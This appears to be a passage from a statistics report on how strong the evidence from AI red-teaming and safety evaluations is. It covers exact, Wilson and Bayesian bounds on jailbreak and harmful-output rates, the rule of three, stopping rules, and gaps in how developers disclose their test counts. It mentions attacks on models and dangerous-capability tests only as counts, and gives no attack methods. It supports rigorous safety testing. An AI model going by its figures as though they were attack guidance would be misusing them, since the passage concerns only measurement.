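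Much of the dispute is about the lower limit. For zero to five events in 100 trials, the upper limits of the two-sided 95% exact and Wilson intervals differ by at most about 0.1 percentage points, so someone who reads only the upper limit will reach practically the same conclusion with either. At a 1% failure rate, whenever the Wilson interval misses the true rate, it lies entirely above it. This makes the model look worse than it is, which is the less dangerous error when someone is deciding whether to release it.

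The lower limit matters when testers want to show that a model fails too often. Suppose a developer has agreed to withdraw a model if testers show that its failure rate exceeds 0.1%. One failure in 100 trials gives a Wilson interval that starts at 0.18%, so the testers would conclude that the model exceeds the threshold. But a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% fails at least once in 9.5% of such tests, almost four times the nominal 2.5%. The exact interval starts at 0.03%, so the testers would have to keep testing.

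One-sided bounds need more care than the ends of a two-sided interval, because the Wilson upper bound is a little too low when few attacks succeed. For one event in 100 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound (z = 1.645) is 4.4%, while the exact bound is 4.7%. For three events, the bounds are 7.3% and 7.6%. When the true failure rate is just above 2.6%, it exceeds the Wilson bound in 7% of 100-trial tests instead of 5%.

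Brown and colleagues knew of this kind of problem, and write that the one-sided errors at Wilson's two ends compensate for each other, which keeps the total coverage close to 95%. They left open whether each end should also be accurate by itself, but suggested that it might depend on whether people use the limits in a one-sided way. People do use them that way when they make a safety claim that a failure rate is below some figure. The exact one-sided bound is the better choice for such a claim, and it raises the upper limit by only about 0.3 points in these examples.

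### How wide is too wide?

An interval can have excellent coverage and still be too wide to be useful. McGrath and Burke (2021) argue in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* that testers should judge an interval's margin of error relative to the rate itself. A margin of 4 percentage points may be fine for a rate of 40%, but it is useless for a rate of 1%. Planning for that margin at a rate of 1% also makes the sample far too small, because the standard Wald formula gives only 24 trials and the resulting Wald interval contains the true rate only 21% of the time.

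Their relative margin is half the interval's width divided by the rate. They aim for 0.5 or less, accept up to 0.75, and consider anything above 1 unacceptable. For a Wald interval, the sample size needed for a relative margin of ε is

n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p)

so at low rates the expected event count, np, has to be about 3.84/ε². A relative margin of 0.5 takes about 15 expected events. That means 1,500 trials at a failure rate of 1% and 15,000 at 0.1%. By this standard, the exact interval for one event in 100 trials fails badly, with a relative margin of 2.7, and three events give 1.3.

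McGrath and Burke conclude that the choice of interval matters less than critics think. They studied four intervals (Wald, exact, Wilson and Agresti–Coull) and found fairly similar coverage in samples large enough for a relative margin of error of 0.5. The Wald interval does much worse in smaller samples, but they regard this as irrelevant because none of the intervals is precise enough to be useful at those sizes.

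That last step goes too far for red-teaming. An operator who can tolerate a failure rate of 10% learns what they need from one event in 100 trials, because the exact upper limit is 5.4%. The relative margin of 2.7 doesn't affect that decision. The t-interval's upper limit of 3.0%, however, could mislead an operator who can tolerate only 4%. A relative margin is the right target for someone who wants to estimate the rate itself, such as a developer tracking whether it has halved since the last version.

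Their figures also overstate how many more trials the exact interval needs when only an upper bound matters. At a rate of 1% and a relative margin of 0.4, they calculate that the exact interval needs 3,300 trials and Wilson's only 2,500. But their formula for the exact interval requires both limits to lie within the margin, while the one for Wilson's requires only that half the interval's total width does. Because both intervals extend further above the observed rate than below it, Wilson's also needs about 3,300 trials to keep its upper limit within 0.4 percentage points of the observed rate. When McGrath and Burke compare how many trials each method needs to keep its coverage near 95%, they also treat coverage that is too high as a fault, a premise that Corcoran and Mehta rejected.

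The following counts show what the methods give in practice. Four events in 328 prompts is a plausible result for a developer's own red-team set. Ten in 520 is the 1.9% rate that Wan and colleagues obtained with one classifier. Eight in 21,720, an example from McGrath and Burke, is the number of people in a large trial who caught COVID-19 after two doses of a vaccine.

| Count | Observed rate | t-interval | Exact | Wilson | Relative margin (exact) |
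|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 328 | 1.22% | 0.03% to 2.4% | 0.33% to 3.09% | 0.48% to 3.09% | 1.1 |
| 10 in 520 | 1.92% | 0.7% to 3.1% | 0.9% to 3.5% | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0.7 |
| 8 in 21,720 | 0.037% | 0.011% to 0.062% | 0.016% to 0.073% | 0.019% to 0.073% | 0.8 |

The vaccine trial had over 40 times as many participants as the classifier test had responses, but its relative margin is slightly larger because it recorded fewer events. McGrath and Burke calculate that, if the true rate equals the observed one, coverage at this sample size is 89% for the Wald interval, 97% for the exact interval and 95% for Wilson's. They consider all the intervals impractically wide. Even so, an upper limit of 0.073% is strong evidence that people rarely fell ill under that trial's conditions.

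A single event provides even less information about the size of a rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures evidence by comparing how likely a result is under two possible rates. One harmful output in 520 prompts is only 1.54 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two. Both rates are also well inside the exact interval, 0.005% to 1.07%. The same result favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about seven to one, since a model with a 1% rate should have failed about five times. This agrees with the exact interval, whose upper limit is only just above 1%.

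The choice of interval can change what failure rate a developer can claim. After four failures in 328 prompts, a developer using the t-interval would report a failure rate below 2.5%. But a model that fails exactly 2.5% of the time produces four or fewer failures in 8.6% of such tests. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 2.8%, so if the 328 trials are independent, the developer can claim a failure rate below 3% but not below 2.5%.

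## What can be concluded when no attack succeeds?

If none of the 328 attacks in the last example had succeeded, the developer could claim a failure rate below 1% instead of 3%. The t-interval isn't useful here because its upper limit is 0% whenever no attack succeeds.

### The rule of three

The chance that n independent trials produce no event, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls as the failure rate rises. The upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to some small value α:

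(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, so the bound after 100 clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. A model with a higher failure rate would get through 100 attacks without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is the exact one-sided bound from the binomial formula, which has only one term when k is zero. It assumes that the tester chose n in advance, and it uses no prior knowledge about the rate.

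The bound can also be approximated without a calculator. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to ln(1/α)/n. For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996, which gives roughly 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in the 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule is conservative because it always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula. For 10 trials it gives 30% instead of 26%, for 20 trials it gives 15% instead of 14%, and for 100 trials the difference hardly matters.

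Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used the rule to warn surgeons, some of whom claimed that their keyhole operations had no complications. They selected published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a major injury to a blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

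The same arithmetic applies to the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If these scenarios were drawn independently from a larger population, the upper bound on the share of that population in which an attack would succeed is 2.3%.

### One clean run, several bounds

Different methods give different upper limits on the failure rate for the same 100 clean trials. The last column of the table shows how often all 100 trials would be clean if the model's true failure rate equaled the limit.

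| Method | Upper limit for 0 in 100 | Chance of a clean run at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| t-interval | 0% | 100% |
| Wilson, one-sided 95% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.7% | 2.3% |

The two-sided exact limit is higher because it allows only a 2.5% error at each end. After a clean run, the lower limit is 0% and no failure rate can lie below it, so the "95%" interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains. The rule of three matches the one-sided exact bound, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that no other popular frequentist method leads to it.

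A report therefore has to say which bound it uses. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, a paper about testing automated evaluators, give both kinds and label them. For one count of 0 in 20 they report a two-sided interval that ends at 16.8%, and for another count of 0 in 20 a one-sided bound of 13.9%. If their tolerance had been 15%, the same evidence would have passed by one convention and failed by the other. (It was 20%, so both pass.)

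### What the bound leaves open

An upper bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, so a model with a smaller upper bound isn't necessarily safer. If 100 attacks on one model and 1,000 on another all fail, the bounds are 3.0% and 0.3%, but the difference comes entirely from the number of trials. Eypasch and colleagues made the same point about small and large surgical series.

A high bound is also not always the cautious number to use in a later calculation. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe a newborn screening test that flagged the daughter of one of them after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate. At that rate, the baby would have less than a 2% chance of being ill, because the disorder affects only 1 in 250,000. If the false-positive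 rate were zero, she would certainly be ill. The "conservative" error rate was therefore the less cautious one for the baby. The three researchers prefer to include prior knowledge and keep the full range of uncertainty.

The rule puts a limit of three on the expected number of failures in a second run of the same size, but the actual number can be higher. A run with three expected failures produces four or more about 35% of the time. After a clean first run, the expected number is probably lower than three. Even so, Tuyl and colleagues calculate that three is a limit on the actual number with only 87.5% to 93.75% confidence, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for future counts.

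Finally, the bound applies to the average failure rate over the prompts the testers sampled from. Suppose that 1 prompt in 200 always breaks the model and the others never do. The average failure rate is then 0.5%, and a random sample of 100 prompts has a 61% chance of including no bad ones. An attacker who finds a bad prompt can use it repeatedly. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes this average risk from the risk of the worst prompt. For a hypothetical sample from a fixed list of records, it calculates that 46 records, or 1.12% of the list, could still leak after a clean result.

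### How many clean trials does a claim need?

Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to bound the failure rate below p:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

The one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate falls below 1% after 299 trials with no successful attack, below 0.1% after 2,995, and below 0.01% after 29,956. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many trials. With the two-sided exact 95% interval, getting the upper limit below 1% takes 368 trials. Bland recommends 350 in *Detecting a single event*, but he takes this number from a table rounded to two digits, and the two-sided upper limit after 350 trials is 1.05%.

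A test that allows no failures can reject models that meet the claim. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim "below 1%", but it gets through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. Testers who expect an occasional failure can decide before testing to allow one, which raises the number of trials needed for the 1% claim to 473. The 0.1% model then passes 92% of the time.

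The opposite mistake is to conclude from a run with no failures that the failure rate is lower than a test of that size can show. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's true failure rate is 0.1%, Kaur calculates a 59% chance of seeing no failures in 520 independent trials. The chance is still 12% with 2,100 trials, the size of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's comparison, although that suite is a multiple-choice quiz and not a set of attacks.

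An example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which Winkler and colleagues also use, shows why this matters when a new version replaces an old one. The usual contrast agent in radiology is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. A new agent as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so this result gives little reason to prefer it. A developer would be in the same position if 0.15% of attacks succeeded against the old model and none of 167 succeeded against the new one.

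### Weak evidence between two small rates

Kaur generalises this argument by applying the earlier comparison of two candidate rates, known as a likelihood ratio, to clean runs. Suppose the question is whether a model's failure rate is 0.1% or half that, a 50% cut being the improvement that Kaur thinks safety reports claim most often. A clean run of 520 trials has these probabilities:

at 0.1%: 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594

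at 0.05%: 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.771

The ratio is 0.594/0.771, or 0.77. A ratio of 1 would favor neither rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher one a probability of 44%, down from 50%.

The clean run still gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Both candidate rates lie well below that bound, and the test can hardly tell them apart. It distinguishes higher rates much better. For example, 520 clean trials are almost 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%.

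When the rates are small, the likelihood ratio between p and p/2 after n clean trials is approximately e^(−np/2). This ratio approaches 1 as p falls, so a test of fixed size is less informative about rarer failures. A tester needs about 2 ln F / p clean trials to shift the odds by a factor of F towards the lower rate. The table compares this number with the number of trials needed for an upper bound.

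| What a clean run should achieve | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound the failure rate below this rate, with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Favour half this rate by 2 to 1 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Favour half this rate by 10 to 1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Favour half this rate by 100 to 1 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The required factor depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's decision rule, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a factor of 100 to 1.

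If the number of trials is limited, clean runs can't provide enough evidence about failure rates below some cutoff. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 approximately independent trials and asks only for 2 to 1 odds in favour of half the rate, which puts the cutoff at about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000 trials. For rarer failures, no feasible test set would be large enough, and Kaur wants developers to rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, has a rate that low.

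This is a single-author preprint. Kaur assumes the same failure rates for all eight suites and takes only the number of items from each suite. The verdicts about which existing suites are adequate depend on whether those rates are realistic, but the likelihood ratios don't, because they follow from the binomial model. The limit of 100,000 trials is also a judgement about budgets, and a developer with the budget to run a million would lower the cutoff tenfold.

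When the higher of the two rates is 1%, a clean run of 520 trials and a run with a single failure both favour the lower rate, by about 14 to 1 and 7 to 1 respectively. Kaur describes the clean run as stronger evidence than the single failure, which is easy to misread as meaning that the clean run could outweigh the failure. A single failure in 520 trials counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

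Better attacks can help more than additional prompts. Suppose an expert's whole campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 9 to 1 in favour of the model being acceptable. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign must also rarely break acceptable models. If it would break them 85% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5 to 1. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unsafe models by running the campaign on a reference model with a known weakness, but says that almost no laboratory reports the result.

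### What counts as one of the n trials

An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. Treating the messages as 100 independent trials would reduce the upper bound from 95% to 3% without any new evidence.

Zhu and Chang show how much the choice of unit can change the upper bound on an error rate. They tested an automated evaluator in a simulation to see how often it reported a stable fault signal where nobody had planted a fault. It raised no false alarms in 20 components of the simulated system, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same results by component and level of demand gave 54 finer units, also with no false alarms, and lowered the bound to 5.4%.

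Both bounds come from the same data, but one concerns the share of components that would ever cause a stable false alarm, and the other concerns combinations of component and demand level. The second bound, 5.4%, is lower but harder to defend, because a component that behaves well at one demand level may be likely to behave well at the others, so the 54 combinations may not be independent. Zhu and Chang chose the component as their unit before the final test and treat the 5.4% as descriptive.

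A red team faces the same choice if it samples 10 answers to each of 50 requests and sees no harmful ones. Counting requests gives 0 in 50, with an upper bound of 5.8% on the probability that a new request yields at least one harmful answer in ten tries. Counting answers gives 0 in 500, with an upper bound of 0.6% on the probability that an answer is harmful, if the answers are independent. If some requests are much more dangerous than others, the 0.6% bound is too low.

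### What developers disclose

Readers can calculate these bounds if a developer publishes the number of trials, the number of events and the unit. Two small surveys suggest that developers often omit this information.

Kaur reviewed nine public documents on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including system cards and technical reports. Only one result in the nine documents was reported with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described how far the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls the review preliminary and promises a fuller one. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so the finding may not hold for the latest system cards.

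Even exact counts can leave the unit unclear. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so a reader can calculate the failure rate per prompt but not per response.

The other survey is an appendix to Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Singh looked for claims of zero or near-zero results from eight developers in documents dated between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected claims had counts:

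| Developer and model | Result | Unit | One-sided 95% bound if units were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 | Attempts at one task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | Reverse-engineering challenges, up to 30 attempts each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | Hacking challenges, 5 to 30 attempts each | 21% |

These tests measured whether a model could do something potentially dangerous, so an event here is a task that the model solves. The bounds in the last column are very high, even though they generously treat the developers' deliberately chosen challenges as a random sample. Four unsolved challenges are compatible with a model that solves half of all similar ones. If Anthropic made exactly 30 attempts at each challenge, someone could instead report 0 in 120 and claim a bound of 2.5%, but that would treat 30 attempts at the same challenge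 as independent.

Four more claims, from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, did not include the number of trials. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% defect rate for self-harm content from its Phi-4-Mini model. Without the number of trials or a rounding rule, a reader can't tell whether 0% means no failures in 50 trials or four in 1,000. Singh found no qualifying document for the eighth developer, Mistral, among 50 news posts.

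Singh warns that the survey can't show how common these practices are. It covers one claim per developer, chosen by a fixed rule that favoured early documents with counts, and a developer who omits the denominator in one place may give it elsewhere. Reports on outside testing have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods.

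Clinical studies without any adverse events did not commonly report a confidence interval either, as *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) noted. A developer can report the exact bound in one extra line: "0 of 520 prompts, one response each; one-sided exact 95% upper bound 0.57%, assuming independent prompts."

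## What does a Bayesian interval add, and how much depends on the prior?

A Bayesian method gives the probability that the failure rate lies in a given range. The exact method doesn't, so a developer who uses it to report a 95% upper bound of 0.57% after 520 clean trials can't say that the rate is below 0.57% with 95% probability. To use a Bayesian method, the tester must first decide how plausible each failure rate was before the test. Statisticians call this starting distribution the prior, and the distribution after the test the posterior.

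### Imaginary trials

The usual prior for a single rate is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

The tester chooses a and b. The binomial probability of k events in n trials is proportional to pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two expressions, so the exponents add up and the posterior is another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) before the test becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after it

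Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, interprets the parameters a and b of a Beta(a, b) prior as extra outcomes added to the data. For example, Beta(1, 99) works like an earlier test in which 1 of 100 attacks succeeded. If 3 of 100 real attacks then succeed, the posterior is Beta(4, 196). Its mean is 2%, halfway between the prior's 1% and the observed 3%.

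A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Given the prior and the binomial model, the tester can say that the failure rate lies inside it with 95% probability, an interpretation people often wrongly give to a confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) lists this interpretation as an attraction of Bayesian methods, although its own toolkit for small AI evaluations uses frequentist methods.

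The posterior also gives the probability that a model meets a target such as a failure rate below 1%. The table shows the results for three priors.

| Prior | Chance that p is below 1%, before the test | The same chance after 0 events in 100 | 95% upper bound after 0 events in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 6% | 84% | 1.9% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 63% | 86% | 1.5% |

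All three testers saw the same 100 failed attacks, but their upper bounds differ by a factor of two.

### When there are no events

The uniform prior treats all failure rates as equally plausible. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) shows that after n clean trials, this prior gives an upper bound of 1 − α^(1/(n+1)). The exact method gives the same bound after n + 1 clean trials, so using the uniform prior has the same effect as adding one clean trial. A Beta(1, 99) prior has the effect of adding 99, which nearly doubles the effective size of a 100-trial test.

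Jeffreys' prior puts more probability near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does. It is appealing because its credible intervals also have roughly the right coverage, though *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) warns that this result needs care with discrete data such as counts. Experts disagree on the best default prior. The statistician Seymour Geisser preferred the uniform prior because Jeffreys' violates the likelihood principle, under which an experiment's design should affect conclusions only through the probability of the observed data.

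More clean trials won't remove this disagreement. After 1,000 of them, the upper bound is 0.30% with the uniform prior and 0.19% with Jeffreys', the same ratio as after 100. The two priors differ mainly in how many imaginary events they add (one for the uniform, half of one for Jeffreys'), and a clean run contains no real events to outweigh them. The 99 imaginary clean trials in the Beta(1, 99) prior, however, lose most of their influence, and its bound is 0.27%, close to the uniform prior's 0.30%. If the 1,000 trials include ten events, all three bounds lie between 1.5% and 1.7%.

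Another candidate is Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), which adds no imaginary trials. It cannot give a 95% interval when no attack succeeds, because the posterior density rises so steeply near zero that the area under it is infinite. *Statistical analysis of event classification in experimental data* (2023) lists all three priors as popular "uninformative" choices, but describes the uniform and Jeffreys' priors as "not really uninformative", since each assigns a definite probability to any range of rates. The uniform prior, for instance, gives a 50% chance that more than half of all attacks succeed, which few people would believe about a leading model.

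A prior can also give a nonzero probability to the system never failing. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes another proposal by Jeffreys. In one version, the prior gives a probability of ¼ to a system that never fails, ¼ to one that always fails, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the rates between. After n clean trials, the probability that the system never fails is (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 98% after 100 trials. This probability reaches 95% after 37 clean trials, and the 95% upper bound is then 0%, the same absurd answer the t-interval gives. With a uniform prior, the probability that the system never fails stays at zero however many trials are clean. No red-team test can distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in a billion attempts, so a conclusion that a model never fails comes almost entirely from the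 prior.

### Do credible intervals have good coverage?

*Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) points out that 95% Bayesian intervals need not reach 95% coverage at every failure rate. Their coverage is 95% on average if the true rates follow the prior. But a regulator who doesn't share the developer's prior will still want to know how often the interval misses the true rate.

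With 100 trials and a true failure rate of 1%, the two-sided interval has 92% coverage under the uniform prior and 98% under Jeffreys' prior. Coverage is lower under the uniform prior because three failures are enough to put the lower limit at 1.09%, above the true rate. Under Jeffreys' prior, the interval excludes the true rate only when there are at least four failures.

A check at one rate and one sample size can be misleading, however. Thulin calculated the lowest coverage of Jeffreys' interval for failure rates between 1% and 99%. With 250 trials, the lowest coverage is about 88%, and it occurs at a rate of 1%, where Jeffreys' prior performed so well with 100 trials. If there are no failures in 250 trials, the interval's upper limit is 0.999%, just below the true rate of 1%.

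For one-sided 95% bounds, the uniform prior is safer than the Jeffreys prior. After 100 trials with no failures, the Jeffreys upper bound is 1.90%. A model with a failure rate just above that has a 15% chance of showing no failures in 100 trials, so the bound's coverage at that rate is only 85%. In larger tests, this drop in coverage occurs at a lower failure rate, but coverage there is still about 85%. The uniform prior's upper bound is 2.92%, and a model with a failure rate just above that has a 5.2% chance of showing no failures, close to the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

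Testers also need to check how their software sets the lower limit. The common equal-tailed interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, so its lower limit is above zero even when there are no failures. With a uniform prior and 100 clean trials, it runs from 0.025% to 3.6%. If the true rate is 0.01%, 99% of 100-trial tests are clean, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. The simplest solution is to set the lower limit to zero when there are no failures. Another is to report the shortest interval that holds 95% of the posterior, here 0% to 2.9%.

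### The exact interval in Bayesian terms

The exact interval takes its lower limit from Beta(k, n − k + 1) and its upper limit from Beta(k + 1, n − k). A credible interval takes both limits from a single posterior, which is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) for a uniform prior. Thulin therefore describes the exact interval as essentially the uniform-prior interval "after the prior information has been removed".

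The exact interval drops one of the uniform prior's two imaginary trials at each end, the event for the lower limit and the clean trial for the upper. Each limit is therefore more cautious than the uniform prior's, which makes the interval wider. Thulin also finds that the exact interval is longer than Jeffreys' interval by about 1/n on average, or one percentage point with 100 trials. At a failure rate of 5%, an exact interval 5 points wide takes about 330 trials, about 40 more than a Jeffreys interval of the same width.

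Beyer and colleagues confuse Bayesian and Clopper–Pearson intervals when they state that a uniform prior leads to the Clopper–Pearson interval. The formula they print gives only the lower limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 75 successful attacks in 150, they report 41.7% to 58.3%, which is the Clopper–Pearson interval, whereas a uniform prior would give 42.1% to 57.9%.

The difference between the two intervals is negligible in their example, but it matters more when events are rare. After three events in 100 trials, the lower limit is 0.6% for the exact interval and 1.1% with a uniform prior. Only the exact interval then contains a true failure rate of 1%, which is why coverage at that rate differs by six points. The mistake could also lead readers to think that the uniform-prior interval has the exact interval's guarantee, or that the exact interval depends on a prior.

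### Are priors arbitrary?

The standard objection to Bayesian intervals is that the tester can influence the result by choosing the prior. Bowyer and colleagues reply that they use only broad uniform priors, so the benchmark results determine the error bars. They accept that an informative prior can shorten an interval, but warn that this requires accurate prior knowledge, which is usually unavailable or unreliable.

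Their main simulation can't answer the objection because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution their Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that credible intervals have the right coverage on average. The relevant evidence is in their appendix, where they keep the uniform prior for the analysis but generate the data from other distributions or from fixed rates. When there are very few questions and the true rates are concentrated in a narrow range, the credible intervals are too wide, but this improves quickly as the number of questions grows. Bayesian coverage is generally at least as good as that of central limit theorem intervals, and often better.

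These tests support using the uniform prior for ordinary benchmarks. They provide less evidence about red-teaming because they omit failure rates near 1% and test only a vague prior. A developer who wants a low upper bound may be tempted to use a confident prior, and a confident prior that is wrong distorts the interval far more than a vague one does.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, that a uniform prior is often unreasonable because testers already know something from earlier models of the same family and from similar tests. Writing the prior down also lets other researchers criticise it. They recommend mildly informative priors that data can easily overturn.

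Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. Prior knowledge helps a developer decide which attacks to test next. But readers of a published safety claim can't easily separate the new evidence from the developer's existing confidence unless the developer also reports k and n.

### Learning from other harm categories

Testers often cover several harm categories with only a few dozen trials in each. Analysing each category separately gives wide intervals, and adding all the counts together hides the differences between categories. HiBayES uses a compromise called partial pooling. Each category has its own rate, but the model assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the categories. As a result, extreme estimates move towards the average, which is called shrinkage.

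Suppose the other categories suggest that failure rates follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, with an average of 1%. With this as the prior, a category with no events in 100 trials gets an estimate of 0.5%, and one with five events gets 3% instead of 5%. The 3% estimate is better if the five events were mostly bad luck, but if the category has a real weakness, pooling it with the others hides part of that weakness. The 95% upper bound for the category with five events is 5.2% with pooling, while the exact bound is 10.2%. The jailbreak times that the FAR.AI speaker gave suggest that categories can differ greatly.

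The priors in Luettgau and colleagues' HiBayES examples suit capability benchmarks but shouldn't be copied for rare failures. The examples use the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where 50% is 0 and 1% is −4.6. The prior for the overall average is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives a rate below 1% a probability of about two in a million. Used on its own for 0 events in 100 trials, this prior produces an upper bound of about 6.5%, more than twice the exact bound. Simulating data from the prior before the analysis, as they advise, would reveal this problem.

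The prior for the spread between categories has the opposite effect. In the same examples, it assumes typical differences of about 0.1 on the logit scale, which near 1% is the difference between 1.0% and 1.1%. The data in those examples easily outweighed this assumption, giving estimates of 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, because there were 1,257 and 6,768 answers. A red team that sees no events in any category has almost no information about how much the categories differ, so the prior determines how strongly they are pooled.

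*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that pooled Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for AI agents. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability is useful when data are scarce, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even if the prior is wrong.

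### Learning from earlier models

A developer may also want to reuse the previous model's test results, for example by counting each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old model had no failures in 1,000 trials, and the developer starts from a uniform prior and runs 100 trials on the new model. The last column shows what happens if an update has introduced a fault and the new model's true failure rate is 3%.

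| Weight of each old trial | Upper bound after 0 events in 100 | Upper bound after 3 events in 100 | Chance that a true rate of 3% exceeds the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.70% | over 99.9% |

At full weight, the old model's record hides the fault almost completely. Three successful attacks in 100 trials would still give a bound of 0.70%, and it would take 24 to raise the bound to 3%. A weight of 0.1 is much safer, but the bound is still too low in one test out of five. If the new data contain few or no successful attacks, they can't be used to determine the right weight.

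A mixture prior reduces this danger. The developer gives, say, 50% probability to the old record at full weight and 50% to a uniform prior, in case the new model is different. Three failures in 100 trials are about 15 times as likely under the uniform prior as under the old record, so the posterior gives the old record little weight and the bound rises to 7.4%. If the 100 trials produce no failures, the posterior odds favor the old record by about 92 to 1 and the bound is 0.29%, compared with an exact bound of 3.0% from the new trials alone. A new model with a failure rate of 1% would produce no failures in 100 trials 37% of the time, and the developer would then report a bound less than a third of the true rate.

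## What changes if testing stops at the first success or covers many categories?

The bounds so far assume that the number of trials, n, is fixed in advance and the number of events, k, is random. But red-teamers often attack until something works, record the success and move on, so k is fixed at one and n is random. This stopping rule changes both the estimate and the interval, even if the trials are independent with a shared failure rate p.

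If testing stops at the kth event, n follows a negative binomial distribution:

P(n trials) = C(n − 1, k − 1) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last trial must be an event, so the other k − 1 events can fall anywhere among the first n − 1 trials.

### Why 1/n is too high

If a tester stops at the first success, on trial n, the natural estimate of the failure rate is 1/n, which is too high on average. At a true failure rate p of 1%, the first success comes on trial 100 on average, but the average of 1/n is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), or about 4.7%. Early successes cause most of the bias. One tester in a hundred succeeds on the first trial and reports a rate of 100%, which adds one percentage point to the average. The relative bias is larger for rarer failures. At a true rate of 0.1%, the average estimate is 0.69%, almost seven times the true rate.

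A red team that attacks 50 similar targets this way should therefore divide its 50 successes by the total number of attempts instead of averaging the 50 reported rates. This overall rate will usually be close to 1%.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane found a simple correction for a single test. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, showed that if counting stops at the kth event, the estimate

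(k − 1)/(n − 1)

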